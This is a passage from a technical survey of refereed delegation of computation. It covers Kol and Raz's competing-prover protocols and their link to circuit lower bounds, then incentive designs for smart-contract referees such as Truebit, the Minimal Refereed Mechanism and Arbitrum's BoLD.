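A cheating curve server wants the referee to use 12 instead of 11 at $w$, so it adds $1 - r$ to this polynomial, which leaves the value at $w'$ unchanged. The secret parameter is $\zeta = 4$, so $z = Z(4) = (11, 25)$. The referee knows from its earlier checks that $\tilde V(11, 25) = 49$. The true polynomial gives 49 at $r = 4$, but the false one gives 46, so the curve server loses. A false polynomial of degree 4 would go undetected for at most four of the 99 possible values of $\zeta$.

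### Why the first false polynomial exposes its sender

If all the polynomials are true, every check succeeds and $v_0$ is the circuit's output, even if one server claimed otherwise at the start. If some polynomial is false, consider the first false one that the referee checks. Its sender is dishonest, so the other server is honest. All the polynomials checked earlier are true, so the referee compares the false polynomial with the correct value. The false polynomial can pass only if it happens to match the true one at the point of comparison.

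Kol and Raz bound the degree of every polynomial in the protocol by $6mh^2$, so a false version of a one-variable polynomial matches the true one at fewer than $6mh^2$ field elements. For $T_\ell$, which has two variables, the Schwartz-Zippel lemma bounds the fraction of points where the two versions match. If the field has at least $12mh^3$ elements, the chance of a match is below $1/h$, as long as the sender knows nothing about the point of comparison.

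To prove that it doesn't, one has to show that later questions reveal nothing about earlier secrets:

- The curve server must not learn $\gamma_\ell$. This number affects only where the line $D_\ell$ starts. Because the line's direction is random, its point at any parameter other than 0 is uniformly random wherever it starts. The next curve depends on the line only through such a point, so it contains no information about $\gamma_\ell$.
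- The curve server must not learn $\zeta_i$ either. This affects only $z_i$, which goes to the line server alone.
- The line server must not learn $\delta_\ell$, which affects the next curve. That curve also passes through a random point, so its position at any parameter outside $H$ is uniformly random, and this is where the next line starts.
- For $\delta_{2m}$, the random third point of $Z_{i+1}$ has the same effect, and makes $z_{i+1}$ uniformly random whatever $w$ and $w'$ are.

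This also explains why the curve $Z_{i+1}$ has degree 2, whereas the single-prover protocol joins $w$ and $w'$ with a line. If $Z_{i+1}$ were a line, $z_{i+1}$ would be collinear with $w$ and $w'$. The line server knows $z_{i+1}$ and knows that $w$ and $w'$ together form one of the points on $D_{2m}$. It could search those points for a pair collinear with $z_{i+1}$, which would usually reveal $\delta_{2m}$.

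The total chance of error is also below $1/h$, even though each layer has $4m+2$ checks and the circuit may have hundreds of layers. A cheating server has to send all its polynomials at once, so it fixes which one is the first false one before learning anything about the secret points, and it succeeds only if the check on that polynomial happens to pass. In the single-prover protocol, as in sum-check, the cheater gets another chance in every round. *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* (2025) gives the resulting error as $O(d \log s / |F|)$, which grows with the depth. Kol and Raz can use a field of the same size for every depth.

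### A circuit of a million gates

For a circuit of size $s = 2^{20}$, about a million gates, Kol and Raz's rules give these parameters:

| Quantity | Rule | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $h$, labels per coordinate | $\log_2 s$, rounded up | 20 |
| $m$, coordinates per label | Smallest $m$ with $h^m \geq s$ | 5 |
| Places on the grid | $h^m$ | 3.2 million |
| Size of the field | At least $12mh^3$ | 480,000 |
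| Bound on the degree | $6mh^2$ | 12,000 |
| Chance of error | At most $1/h$ | 1/20 |

Four coordinates would not be enough, because $20^4$ is only 160,000. The bound of 1/20 is loose, since 12,000 is one fortieth of 480,000 and the few parameters that the referee avoids hardly change this.

Even an error rate of one in forty is too high. Running eleven copies of the protocol in parallel reduces an error probability of 1/20 to about 6 in a million. Using a larger field reduces the error further and adds less communication. With about $2^{61}$ elements, each number takes 61 bits instead of 19, so the messages roughly triple in length, and the chance of error falls below one in 100 trillion.

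The depth affects the length of the messages but not the error. The servers send 22 polynomials per layer, 11 each. Most of the data comes from $T_\ell$, which may need a coefficient for every pair of powers of $r$ and $t$. Its degree is at most 190 in $r$ and at most $760\ell$ in $t$, so $T_{10}$ can have 1.45 million coefficients. The ten polynomials $T_1, \ldots, T_{10}$ together have about 8 million, or 19 megabytes per layer. Kol and Raz allow only $6mh^2$ coefficients per polynomial, which is enough for one variable but not for two. Their theorem still holds because the corrected number is also polylogarithmic, meaning at most a power of $\log s$.

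At this size, the protocol saves the referee no work. A circuit of depth 100 would require 1.9 gigabytes of messages, while the referee could evaluate a million gates in a fraction of a second. The protocol does better on larger circuits, because the messages grow only with powers of $\log s$. For $2^{40}$ gates, the same calculation gives $h = 40$, $m = 8$ and about 265 million coefficients per layer. With 100 layers, the referee would receive about 27 billion numbers instead of evaluating a trillion gates.

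Reading the input takes the referee little time by comparison. It needs the extension of the input at just one point, $z_d$, which it can compute in time $n$ times a power of $\log n$. The unused places on the grid add no work, because they all hold 1 and the extension of a table filled with ones is the constant 1. The referee can therefore start from 1 and subtract one product for each 0 in the input. The point depends only on the referee's own random numbers, so the referee can compute this value before it contacts the servers and keep that one number in place of the input.

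### Asking the servers about the wiring

Only the second check in each layer requires the referee to know the circuit. For this check, the referee needs the value of $\tilde\beta_i(z_i, w, w')$, which depends on the wiring of the whole layer. For an arbitrary circuit, computing this value can take time polynomial in $s$, which defeats the purpose of delegation.

In the 2008 protocol, the verifier needs the values of the wiring polynomials at points that depend only on its own random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues note that it can therefore compute these values before the input arrives. The referee can do the same here. This preparation takes time proportional to the size of the circuit, so it helps a referee who has time beforehand and needs a quick answer later.

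For log-space uniform circuits, the servers can supply the values instead. Kol and Raz observe that a machine with memory proportional to $\log s$ can compute $\tilde\beta_i$. Computing it is therefore a PSPACE problem relative to the short input $(z_i, w, w')$, so the servers can dispute its value in a second, smaller refereed game. Feige and Kilian's game would work, but the honest server might need more than polynomial time, so Kol and Raz use their own protocol again. A computation with logarithmic memory has a shallow circuit of polynomial size, and the circuit's wiring is regular enough that the referee can evaluate its wiring polynomials without the servers' help.

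The referee can't simply send $(z_i, w, w')$ to both servers, because this would reveal the secret points. But each server already knows part of it. The curve server knows $w$ and $w'$, which are $Z_{i+1}(0)$ and $Z_{i+1}(1)$, and it knows the curve that contains $z_i$. It adds to its reply the polynomial

$$A_i(t) = \tilde\beta_i(Z_i(t), w, w').$$

The line server knows $z_i$ and the line that contains the pair $(w, w')$, and it adds

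$$B_i(t) = \tilde\beta_i(z_i, D_{2m}(t)).$$

The referee reads the value it wants from both polynomials, at $\zeta_i$ in the first and at $\delta_{2m}$ in the second. If the two values agree, they are correct, because one server is honest. If they differ, the smaller game determines which is correct and so settles the whole dispute.

To keep the protocol in one round, the referee must send the questions for the smaller game before it knows whether the servers will disagree, or about what. Kol and Raz have it send a separate set of questions for every possible dispute. As far as each server knows, the unknown point could be any field element, and so could each of the two conflicting values, so the number of sets per layer is the cube of the field size. This is polylogarithmic in $s$, but for a field of 480,000 elements it is more than $10^{17}$, and the larger field that reduces the error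 with so little extra work would make it far larger. In practice, the referee would do better to allow a second round and use it only if the servers disagree about the wiring.

### The limits on depth and on the servers' work

With these additions, the referee's time is $d$ times a power of $\log s$, plus the time to read the input. A circuit that simulates a processor one step at a time has about as many layers as the program has steps. For the genome job's trillion steps, the referee would have to go through a trillion layers, each with its own set of polynomials, while binary search would take 40 rounds and a few kilobytes. The one-round protocol is worthwhile only if there is a known way to do most of the computation in parallel.

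The honest servers also do much more work than evaluating the circuit. Their running time is polynomial in $s$, as the 2011 definition requires, but the polynomial can be large. In the example with a million gates, calculating one value of $\Phi_{i,1}$ directly requires adding $20^9$ terms, or about 500 billion. The curve server needs enough of these values to determine a polynomial with up to 145,000 coefficients, the first of the ten polynomials it sends for the layer.

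Later work has greatly reduced the prover's computation in the single-prover protocol. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, credit Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler with early improvements. The 2026 version, for approximate arithmetic with complex numbers, lets the prover compute all its messages in $O(s \log s)$ operations once it has the gate values. These improvements don't carry over directly to the curve server. A single prover computes each partial sum for one set of random numbers that the referee has already revealed. The curve server has to cover every point of its curves because the referee's choice of points is hidden from it.

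## Fewer bits for more rounds, and a link to circuit lower bounds, 2011 to 2014

In the one-round protocol, the servers send polynomials for every layer of the circuit, so the messages grow in proportion to its depth. If the referee can afford a few more rounds, it can first find a thin slice of the circuit that contains a dispute, and then ask for polynomials only for that slice. Kol and Raz proved that for a circuit of size $s$ and depth $d$, and any number of rounds $r$ from 1 to $\log_2 d$, the parties need to exchange only

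$$d^{1/r} \cdot \mathrm{polylog}(s)$$

bits, where $\mathrm{polylog}(s)$ stands for some fixed power of $\log s$. The referee errs with probability at most $1/\log s$, and the honest servers still run in time polynomial in $s$. The single-prover protocol of 2008 takes $d \cdot \mathrm{polylog}(s)$ rounds and as many bits.

Take a circuit with $2^{40}$ gates and a depth of 4,096. At this size, the one-round protocol needs about 265 million coefficients per layer.

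| Rounds | Depth factor, $d^{1/r}$ | Layers left after each search round | Coefficients in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | No search | 1.1 trillion |
| 2 | 64 | 64 | 17 billion |
| 3 | 16 | 256, 16 | 4.2 billion |
| 4 | 8 | 512, 64, 8 | 2.1 billion |
| 12 | 2 | 2,048, 1,024, …, 2 | 0.5 billion |

With one round, the referee would receive about as many numbers as the circuit has gates, so delegation would save it no work. The second round cuts the total by a factor of 64 and the third by another factor of 4. Further rounds save less because the communication for a single layer remains. Once $r$ reaches $\log d / \log\log s$, the depth factor falls to $\log s$ and the total communication is polylogarithmic in $s$. Three rounds are enough to reach this point in the example.

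### Searching the layers

The search uses the curves and points of the one-round protocol. For each layer $i$, the referee has a curve $Z_i$ and a secret parameter $\zeta_i$, which together give the point $z_i = Z_i(\zeta_i)$. In each search round, it does the following:

1. It picks layers that divide the remaining range into nearly equal parts.
2. For each of these layers, it sends $Z_i$ to the curve server and $z_i$ to the line server.
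3. The curve server returns a polynomial $U_i$, which should give the values of $\tilde V_i$ along the whole curve. The line server returns one number $u_i$, which should be $\tilde V_i(z_i)$.
4. The referee compares $U_i(\zeta_i)$ with $u_i$. It keeps a part of the range where the two are equal at the end nearer the input and different at the end nearer the output.

Such a part exists because the servers start from the same input and claim different outputs. If they disagree even about the input layer, the referee settles the dispute at once by computing $\tilde V_d(z_d)$ from the input.

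With three rounds and a depth of 4,096, the referee first asks about every 256th layer. Layers count from the output, so suppose the servers agree at layer 3,072 and disagree at layer 2,816. In the second round, the referee asks about every 16th layer between these two and finds that they agree at 2,960 and disagree at 2,944. Two search rounds have left a slice of 16 layers. (To allow for rounding, Kol and Raz divide the range into $2\lceil d^{1/r} \rceil$ parts, which is 32 here. They guarantee a slice of at most 32 layers, though in this case about four would remain.)

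In the last round, the referee runs the one-round protocol on the slice, with two changes. First, it starts from the agreed value $u_{2960}$ instead of a value computed from the input. The agreed value must be correct because one of the servers that gave it is honest. Second, if all the usual checks succeed, the referee compares the value they produce for $\tilde V_{2944}(z_{2944})$ with $u_{2944}$. It accepts the line server's answer if the two match and the curve server's if they don't.

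The two search rounds add little communication. For each layer, the curve server sends at most 625 coefficients and the line server sends one number, so the two rounds together take about 54 kilobytes, compared with 12 gigabytes for the last round.

The search can go wrong if the curve server sends a false polynomial that happens to give the right value at $\zeta_i$. The referee would then treat the layer as agreed and might later rely on the false polynomial. Here, each false polynomial has about a one in 10,000 chance of giving the right value. A cheater could try to improve its odds by sending false polynomials for many layers at once. The referee can keep this from helping by always moving to the disagreement nearest the input. The cheater then succeeds in a round only if the false polynomial nearest the input gives the right value.

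### Secret points in place of hashes

Here the referee compares values of $\tilde V_i$ at a secret point, which serve as fingerprints of whole layers, much as it compares digests of the machine's memory in the search over time steps. A cheater with enough computing power could find two memories with the same digest, but that power wouldn't help the curve server guess $\zeta_i$.

The line server knows $z_i$ and could easily invent a false layer with the right value there. This gains it nothing, because the referee asks it only for that value, which does no harm if it is right. A wrong value starts a dispute that the line server will probably lose.

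The fingerprint has two disadvantages compared with a Merkle root. A server can't use it to prove the value of a single gate, so the search can't end with a one-step check. One layer of the example has 268 million gates on average, and the referee needs the curves and lines to settle a dispute about a layer. The referee must also keep the fingerprint's parameters secret, so a public program can't replace the referee as it can in the hash-based protocol.

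Extra rounds also make very deep circuits manageable for the referee. With seven rounds, even the $2^{40}$ layers of a circuit that simulates a program step by step contribute a factor of only about 53. The servers' work remains an obstacle. A circuit with a gate for every bit of a four-gigabyte memory at every step has about $2^{75}$ gates, and an honest server has to evaluate them all. For such programs, binary search with hashes still takes far less work.

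### A referee that doesn't read the circuit

If the circuit is log-space uniform, the referee can ask the servers about the wiring of the slice and settle any dispute with a smaller game, as in the one-round protocol. Kol and Raz also describe a simpler version that uses two extra rounds but doesn't need a separate set of questions for every possible dispute. Once the servers have sent all their polynomials for the slice, they can't change them, so the referee can reveal $z_i$, $w$ and $w'$ for each layer and ask both servers for the wiring values. If the servers disagree, the referee picks one disputed value and uses the last round for the smaller game.

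Preparing questions for all 4,096 layers would again take the referee time proportional to the depth, so it prepares each layer's questions only when it needs them. It can do this because the questions for one layer don't depend on those for any other. In the example, it needs questions for about 46 layers, 30 in the search and 16 in the slice. Its total running time is then $d^{1/r} \cdot \mathrm{polylog}(s)$, plus the time to read the input.

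Log-space uniform circuits of polynomial size solve exactly the problems in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. The result therefore covers all of P, although deep circuits need more rounds. Proof systems with a single prover use the same approach to wiring. Das and colleagues use a separate proof for the wiring values, based on an auxiliary circuit whose own wiring the verifier can evaluate directly.

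### Two players who each hold half the input

The protocol also gives a way to prove that some functions have no small circuits, because the referee needs only one number that depends on the input, $\tilde V_d(z_d)$.

Communication complexity studies how few bits two players, Alice and Bob, must exchange to compute a function of an input when each holds half of it. Both have unlimited computing power. Aaronson and Wigderson connected this setting with proof systems based on low-degree extensions in *Algebrization* (2008), and Kol and Raz credit them with the version that has competing provers. In that version, both provers know the whole input. One argues that the function's value is 1 and the other that it is 0, and the players question them over private channels. The protocol's communication complexity is the total number of bits that all four parties exchange.

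Alice can play the referee even though she has only half of the input. The low-degree extension is a sum with one term for each input bit, so each player can add up the terms for their own half. Alice sends Bob the point $z_d$, Bob replies with his part of the sum, and Alice adds her own.

Suppose the input is 1, 0, 1, 1, which has the extension $1 - z_2 + z_1 z_2$. Alice holds the first two bits and Bob the last two. At the point $(3, 5)$, modulo 101, the four bits have the weights 8, −10, −12 and 15. Alice's part is 8. Bob's part is −12 + 15 = 3, and he sends only this one number, however long the input is. The two parts add up to 11, which matches the formula.

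Any function with a circuit of size $s$ and depth $d$ therefore has an $r$-round protocol in this model that uses $d^{1/r} \cdot \mathrm{polylog}(s)$ bits. The circuit doesn't have to be uniform, because Alice has unlimited time to study it.

The contrapositive of this statement offers a way to prove circuit lower bounds. A function in NC has circuits of polynomial size and polylogarithmic depth, so it has a one-round protocol whose bit count is at most some power of $\log n$. Proving that a function needs more bits than any power of $\log n$ in one round would therefore show that it is outside NC. Proving that it needs this many bits even with $O(\log n / \log\log n)$ rounds would rule out polynomial-size circuits of any depth.

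Aaronson and Wigderson had already found consequences of this kind. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold a logical formula of size $N$, and a single prover wants to convince them that some assignment satisfies both. If no protocol can do this with $\mathrm{polylog}(N)$ bits, then NL ≠ NP, where NL is a class of problems that need only logarithmic memory. They also gave a condition for P ≠ NP, which concerns one verifier who reads a few bits of a formula and exchanges a few bits with two competing provers. According to Kol and Raz, the earlier work gave one-round protocols with polylogarithmic cost only for problems solvable in logarithmic memory, so their result extends these protocols to NC.

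### A route that nobody has completed

Nobody appears to have proved a circuit lower bound this way by late 2026. Most functions are certainly hard in models like this one, because there are far more functions than cheap protocols. Aaronson and Wigderson make this counting argument for a model with one prover. The difficulty is to prove it for an explicit function, and researchers have struggled with this even in weaker models:

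- In a Merlin–Arthur protocol, a single prover sends one message before the players toss their coins. Here explicit lower bounds do exist. Klauck proved in 2003 that two players who want to check that their sets have no element in common need about $\sqrt{n}$ bits. *BQP^cc is not contained in MA^cc* (2026) adds an explicit function that costs at least about $N^{1/12}$ bits in this model, but only about $(\log N)^3$ for players who exchange quantum messages.
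- In an Arthur–Merlin protocol, the prover sees the coins first. Gavinsky (2018), in *The layer complexity of Arthur-Merlin-like communication*, noted that nobody had proved a lower bound above logarithmic for an explicit function.
- If two competing provers each submit one statement and the players ask nothing, the model is the communication version of $S_2^p$. Göös, Pitassi and Watson (2018), in *The Landscape of Communication Complexity Classes*, reported no nontrivial lower bound for any explicit function there either.

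A standard way to prove lower bounds is to show that the messages must carry a certain amount of information about the input. Arthur–Merlin protocols are hard to analyse partly because this method can fail for them. Göös, Pitassi and Watson showed in *Zero-Information Protocols and Unambiguity in Arthur–Merlin Communication* that every yes-or-no function has an Arthur–Merlin protocol in which the proof leaks no information about the input when the answer is yes.

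One-round protocols with competing provers can simulate the last two models if Alice and Bob may talk after the provers reply. The 2011 version of Kol and Raz's definition allows this, so a strong lower bound there would also settle the open questions about those two models. In the 2014 version, Alice and Bob talk only before they question the provers. The circuit protocol still works, because the point $z_d$ doesn't depend on the replies. A lower bound for this more restricted model would therefore still show that a function is outside NC, and might be easier to prove.

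Later researchers have used the connection between communication and low-degree extensions mainly to show what current techniques can't prove. A proof technique "algebrizes" if it still works when the computers can consult an arbitrary extra function and its low-degree extension. Aaronson and Wigderson showed that no such technique can settle P versus NP, and used communication lower bounds to prove similar limits for other problems. *New Algebrization Barriers to Circuit Lower Bounds via Communication Complexity of Missing-String* (Chen, Hu and Ren, 2025) extended this to circuit lower bounds, using the communication problem of finding a string that is missing from a given list.

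## Paid servers, collusion and contracts as referees, 2017 to 2024

Refereed delegation needs one honest server, but strangers who rent out their computers for money may have no reason to be honest. Teutsch and Reitwießner, whose Truebit system hires such strangers, rejected the assumption of an honest server as unrealistic. They argued that probably nobody in a large public system donates computing time out of loyalty. They assumed instead that everyone maximises profit, and looked for payments that make honest work the most profitable choice.

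### A smart contract as the referee

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together. These computers all run the contract and check each other's results, so people who don't trust one another can still trust its output. Because every computer repeats every step, contracts are practical only for short computations. A contract is therefore much like the 2011 referee, reliable but with little computing power, and it can run the hash-based protocol because that protocol needs no secrets.

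Truebit (2017) and Arbitrum (2018), which processes transactions on behalf of the Ethereum blockchain, both use a contract as the referee. This changes the 2011 model in several ways:

- **Deposits.** A server must lock up money before it takes part, and forfeits it if it loses a dispute.
- **Open entry.** Anyone with a deposit can post an answer or challenge one, and one person can take part under many names.
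- **Deadlines.** Usually a single server posts an answer, and the contract accepts it unless somebody objects in time. Ye and colleagues give a week as a common waiting period.
- **Public messages.** Anyone can read a server's message before sending their own.

In the 2011 model, the referee always has a second answer to compare with the first, but in these systems a false answer stands unless an honest party is watching and objects. Even when anyone can take part, the checks may not be independent. Ye and colleagues point out that leading systems make all participants run the same approved software in disputes, so a bug in it could let a false result pass.

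The waiting period is long because an attacker may be able to keep honest messages off the blockchain for a while. Truebit's designers assumed that nobody could censor individual messages. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for a new Arbitrum dispute protocol, allows for about a week of censorship, although the moves in a dispute normally take only hours.

### The verifier's dilemma

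Checking a posted answer by rerunning the program takes about as much computation as producing it. If servers rarely cheat, a checker rarely finds anything, and it is less work to assume that somebody else has checked, as *Shades of Finality and Layer 2 Scaling* (2022) notes. But if everybody assumes this, servers can cheat without being caught. This is the verifier's dilemma, which Teutsch and Reitwießner describe for blockchain miners, who must check each other's blocks without pay.

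Suppose a job pays $20 and costs $10 to compute, while a made-up answer costs nothing. The only potential checker would also spend $10 to rerun the job. A server caught cheating loses a $1,000 deposit to the checker.

If the server never cheats, the checker loses $10 on every check and stops checking. If the checker never checks, the server earns $20 by cheating instead of $10 by working. The only equilibrium is one in which both choose at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent:

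- The server cheats with probability $p$, where $1000p = 10$. This gives 1%.
- The checker checks with probability $q$, where $20(1-q) - 1000q = 10$. This also gives about 1%.

About 99% of the false answers therefore go undetected. Raising the deposit to $10,000 reduces both cheating and checking to 0.1% of jobs, so the contract still accepts nearly every false answer.

### Planting errors for checkers to find

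Teutsch and Reitwießner considered two simple remedies. Paying people to check doesn't work, because a checker can take the money and report that all is well without checking. Paying only for errors doesn't resolve the dilemma. Truebit therefore pays for errors and ensures that some exist by requiring the server to submit a wrong answer in about one job in a thousand. A checker who reports it wins a jackpot. In the example, the jackpot has to be at least $10,000 to cover a thousand checks at $10 each.

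Nobody but the server may know in advance which errors are planted, and the server must not know until it has done the work:

1. Before the job, the server publishes the hash of a private random string.
2. It computes the answer and publishes two hashes, one of the right answer and one of a wrong answer.
3. The next block of the blockchain supplies more random bits. Together with the private string, they determine whether the server must submit the wrong answer.
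4. The server names one of the two hashes as its answer, and the checkers decide whether to challenge it.
5. The server reveals its string. If it planted the error, the challengers share the jackpot and the customer gets the other answer.

If challengers split a fixed jackpot, one of them could take most of it by entering under a hundred names. Truebit therefore halves the total payout for each extra challenge, so $k$ challengers share $J/2^{k-1}$, where $J$ is the payout for a single challenge. If $J$ is $16,000, a lone challenger who adds a second name receives $8,000 in total instead of $16,000.

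This rule creates another danger. An attacker can enter a hundred times to wipe out a jackpot and discourage other checkers. Once they have left, the attacker can submit a false answer. Teutsch and Reitwießner advise checkers to choose jobs at random, so that the attacker can't predict which jobs will go unchecked. With an average of five honest checkers per job, the chance that a given job gets none is below $e^{-5}$, or about 0.7%.

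Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that for this protection customers must pay a tax of 500% to 5,000% of the cost of the computation, or $50 to $500 for the $10 job. Hiring a second server would cost far less, if both servers could be trusted to do the work. The scheme also needed repairs within months. One critic noticed that a server could reveal its random string early, so checkers would know there was no jackpot to win. Others found that a server could commit to two wrong answers. The designers added penalties for early disclosure and let checkers challenge either answer.

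*Looking for Attention* (2025) uses random tests to see whether checkers are paying attention. It notes that dispute protocols still assume at least one honest and diligent checker with enough motivation to act.

### The Minimal Refereed Mechanism

Kong, Peikert and colleagues (2019), in *Outsourcing Computation*, went back to hiring two servers for the same job. They objected that, in Truebit's equilibrium, servers should sometimes skip the work and report at random. This is the problem in the example above, though their summary of Truebit leaves out the planted errors meant to solve it. Their Minimal Refereed Mechanism doesn't assume that either server is honest. It sets the payments so that honest computation is the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither server can gain by changing its strategy alone.

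Let the program take at most $T$ steps and use memory $S$. We can write its execution trace as a table with one row per configuration. A server builds a Merkle tree over each row, then joins the roots of the rows in a larger tree. The mechanism has four steps:

1. The referee draws a hash function at random and gives the program to both servers.
2. Each server privately commits to its answer, the number of steps $t$ and the root of the whole table.
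3. If the commitments match, the referee pays each server $d_1(t)$.
4. If they differ, the referee holds an arbitration and declares each server a winner or a loser. A winner receives $d_2$ and a loser receives nothing.

When the roots differ, the referee works down the tree. At each node, both servers send the hashes of its two children. The referee checks that these produce the parent's hash, then moves to the leftmost child on which the servers disagree. This leads to the first block of memory where the tables differ. The referee then tests both claims with a one-step check that starts from the relevant block in the previous row. A server loses if its hashes are inconsistent. If the roots match but the answers or lengths don't, the referee checks where the program halted and what the last row contains.

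The path down the tree has about $\log S + \log T$ levels, so arbitration takes $O(\log S + \log T)$ time and space. If both servers are honest, the referee only compares their commitments.

Committing to the whole table also prevents guessing. A lazy server could guess a yes-or-no answer correctly half the time, but it couldn't guess the root. To prove this, Kong and colleagues treat the hash function as a random oracle, whose output nobody can predict without computing it.

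### Why honesty is the only equilibrium

Let $M(t)$ be the cost of computing $t$ steps and the Merkle tree, and let $M_c = M(T)$ be its maximum. Let $M_{ap}$ be the most that an honest server can spend on an arbitration, and $b$ a small profit. The payments are

$$d_1(t) = M(t) + b, \qquad d_2 = 2(M_c + M_{ap}) + 2b.$$

Take a job that uses all $T$ steps, with $M_c$ = $100, $M_{ap}$ = $1 and $b$ = $5. The referee then pays $105 to each server if they agree and $212 to the winner of an arbitration. Suppose the servers consider submitting the same made-up commitment, which costs them nothing. Their profits are:

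| | B is honest | B submits the agreed lie |
|---|---|---|
| **A is honest** | A: $5, B: $5 | A: $111, B: $0 |
| **A submits the agreed lie** | A: $0, B: $111 | A: $105, B: $105 |

If the servers lie together, each earns $105, but either one can earn $111 by computing the true answer and winning the arbitration. Honesty is also the better choice if the other server is honest. The servers therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, in which the referee benefits when one betrays the other.

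The servers might also submit two different lies. The arbitration then guarantees nothing, and a liar may win $212 without doing the work. Suppose A wins this way with probability $p$ and B with probability $q$. By switching to honesty, A would give up $101 whenever it would have won and gain $111 whenever it would have lost. A therefore has no reason to switch only if $101p \geq 111q$. For B, the condition is $101q \geq 111p$. Adding the two gives

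$$101(p+q) \geq 111(p+q),$$

which is possible only if both probabilities are zero. In the full proof, Kong and colleagues also allow for servers that mix strategies, guess the right root or find a hash collision. The profit $b$ must be large enough to outweigh those small chances, but it can approach zero as they do.

The equilibrium does not guarantee that honesty is a server's best strategy whatever the other server does. If B stops after $i$ rows and reports the result as final, A can win by computing one more row and inserting a false halt after it. Kong and colleagues accept this limitation, because a rational B would not stop early if it expected A to be rational too.

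In equilibrium, the referee pays $210 for work that costs one server $100. A customer with many jobs can give most of them to only one server, which Kong and colleagues say nearly halves the overhead.

The servers' extra work is a greater obstacle. Each step changes one part of a row, so a server must update a path of about $\log S$ hashes, which brings its total work to $O(S + T\log S + T)$. This is about $\log S$ times the work of running the program, if a hash counts as one operation. For a memory of $2^{27}$ cells, a server computes about 29 hashes per step. At 200 processor cycles per hash, that is 5,800 cycles for a step that might otherwise take one. This overhead is not far below the 10,000-fold estimate for cryptographic proofs. The 2011 protocol avoids most of this work by hashing only the configurations that the referee asks about.

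### Servers that make binding deals

Kong and colleagues allow the servers to communicate but not to make binding promises, such as an agreement to share their payments later. This condition is essential because a traitor in the example earns only $6 more than a loyal colluder, so a side contract fining a traitor $7 would make lying together the better choice for both servers.

The referee could raise $d_2$ to make betrayal more tempting, but the servers could raise their fine just as easily. A higher prize also encourages staged disputes. Two colluding servers can submit tables with the same false rows up to some point, after which one of them computes the next step correctly. That server wins $212, which is already slightly more than the $210 they would get by agreeing, and the referee accepts a false answer. A company that owns both servers doesn't need a side contract, and with open entry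 the referee may have no way to tell that they share an owner.

Dong and colleagues had addressed side contracts in 2017. As *Earn While You Reveal* (2023) explains, they used a "Prisoner's Contract", in which both servers pay deposits and an honest server receives a reward from a cheater's deposit. If the servers sign their own contract to collude, a "Traitor's Contract" offers a reward and protection from punishment to a server that reports the plan. Each server then has to fear that the other will report first. Kong and colleagues point out that this design requires a referee who can occasionally run the whole program. It also can't help when the two servers have the same owner, because there is no separate party to report.

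### Copying a published answer

The Minimal Refereed Mechanism requires private commitments, but a contract's messages are public. Nabi describes the resulting copy attack, in which the first server posts its answer and the second reads it and posts the same one. The contract receives two matching answers and pays both servers.

A second server that only wants to save work can copy the first server's answer. The customer then pays for a second computation that never took place and, if the first server lied, accepts a false answer. *Smart Contracts for Incentivized Outsourcing of Computation* (Küpçü and Safavi-Naini, 2021) shows that this attack defeats every earlier incentive scheme with a correctness proof once a contract runs the scheme.

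To detect copying, Nabi tests the servers when their answers match. Each server must post the root of a Merkle tree over the configurations of its run, and the contract then requests the path to a different leaf from each one. Suppose there are eight leaves. The first server has to give the path for leaf 1, which contains $h_1$, $h_2$, $h_{34}$ and $h_{5678}$, and the second has to give the path for leaf 3, which contains $h_3$, $h_4$, $h_{12}$ and $h_{5678}$. A copier can compute $h_{12}$ from the first reply and copy $h_{5678}$, but it doesn't have $h_3$ or $h_4$. The test only catches copying from an unwilling server, because colluding servers could share the whole tree.

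The same research group extended its work in *Refereed Delegation of Computation Using Smart Contracts*, published in 2024. The paper gives a two-server and an $n$-server protocol, which both adapt the 2011 method to use a contract as referee. The proofs use universal composability, which compares a protocol with an ideal world where an incorruptible party computes the answer. The protocol is secure if, for every attack on it, there is an attack in the ideal world that looks the same to an outside observer who chooses the inputs and sees the outputs. An attacker can then do no more than it could against the incorruptible party. The group built a prototype on Ethereum and measured the cost of an example computation.

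One of its members, Avizheh, found similar problems in other protocols that replace a trusted referee with a contract (*Secure Smart Contract-based Computation (Verifiable computation, Fair two-party protocols, and Resource sharing)*, 2024). Public messages also make it much harder to keep the parties' data private.

### How false challengers delay the answer

When anyone can enter, an attacker willing to lose deposits can take part under many names. The pairwise method of 2011 still gives the right answer, and does so quickly if all matches run at once. But if $M$ honest parties face $N$ dishonest ones, the honest side must pay $M$ deposits and the fees for $MN$ matches. The version of Arbitrum launched in 2020 lowered these costs by limiting each party to one match at a time, but this made long delays possible.

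In each match, both parties have a clock that runs while it is their turn, as in chess. Each clock must allow for censorship, so suppose it starts with one week. A match can then last two weeks. Alvarez and colleagues describe how an attacker with $N$ identities can exploit this:

1. One identity posts a false answer, and the other $N-1$ support the correct one.
2. The attacker arranges for the false answer to face these accomplices before it faces any honest party.
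3. Each accomplice plays as slowly as possible and then loses on purpose.

An accomplice can lose while supporting the correct answer because it can give a false digest for the midpoint, so the contract must not reject an answer just because one of its supporters has lost. An honest party can't rely on other supporters either, so it needs its own deposit. The attack lasts about $2N$ weeks for $N$ identities, or about 16 weeks for eight. To prevent it, Arbitrum admitted only approved participants, a little over ten of them.

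A knockout tournament is faster. Cartesi, another blockchain system, published such a design in 2022. All matches in a round run at the same time, and each eliminates one of two answers. With eight false answers and one true one, the number falls from 9 to 5, 3, 2 and finally 1. These four rounds take up to eight weeks, or five with an improvement to the clocks that Alvarez and colleagues suggest. The worst-case delays in weeks are:

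| Deposits the attacker pays | One match at a time | Tournament | Tournament with improved clocks | BoLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| 100 | 200 | 14 | 8 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 11 | 2 |

### What BoLD guarantees

BoLD settles a dispute within two clock periods, or one if nobody censors messages, however many false answers the attacker posts. Like the Minimal Refereed Mechanism, it makes every party commit to the whole execution history. This commitment fixes the midpoint digest, so a party can't substitute a false one without finding a hash collision. An accomplice therefore can't defend the correct answer and lose on purpose. As a result, honest parties need only one deposit between them, and each can continue where another left off without trusting that party.

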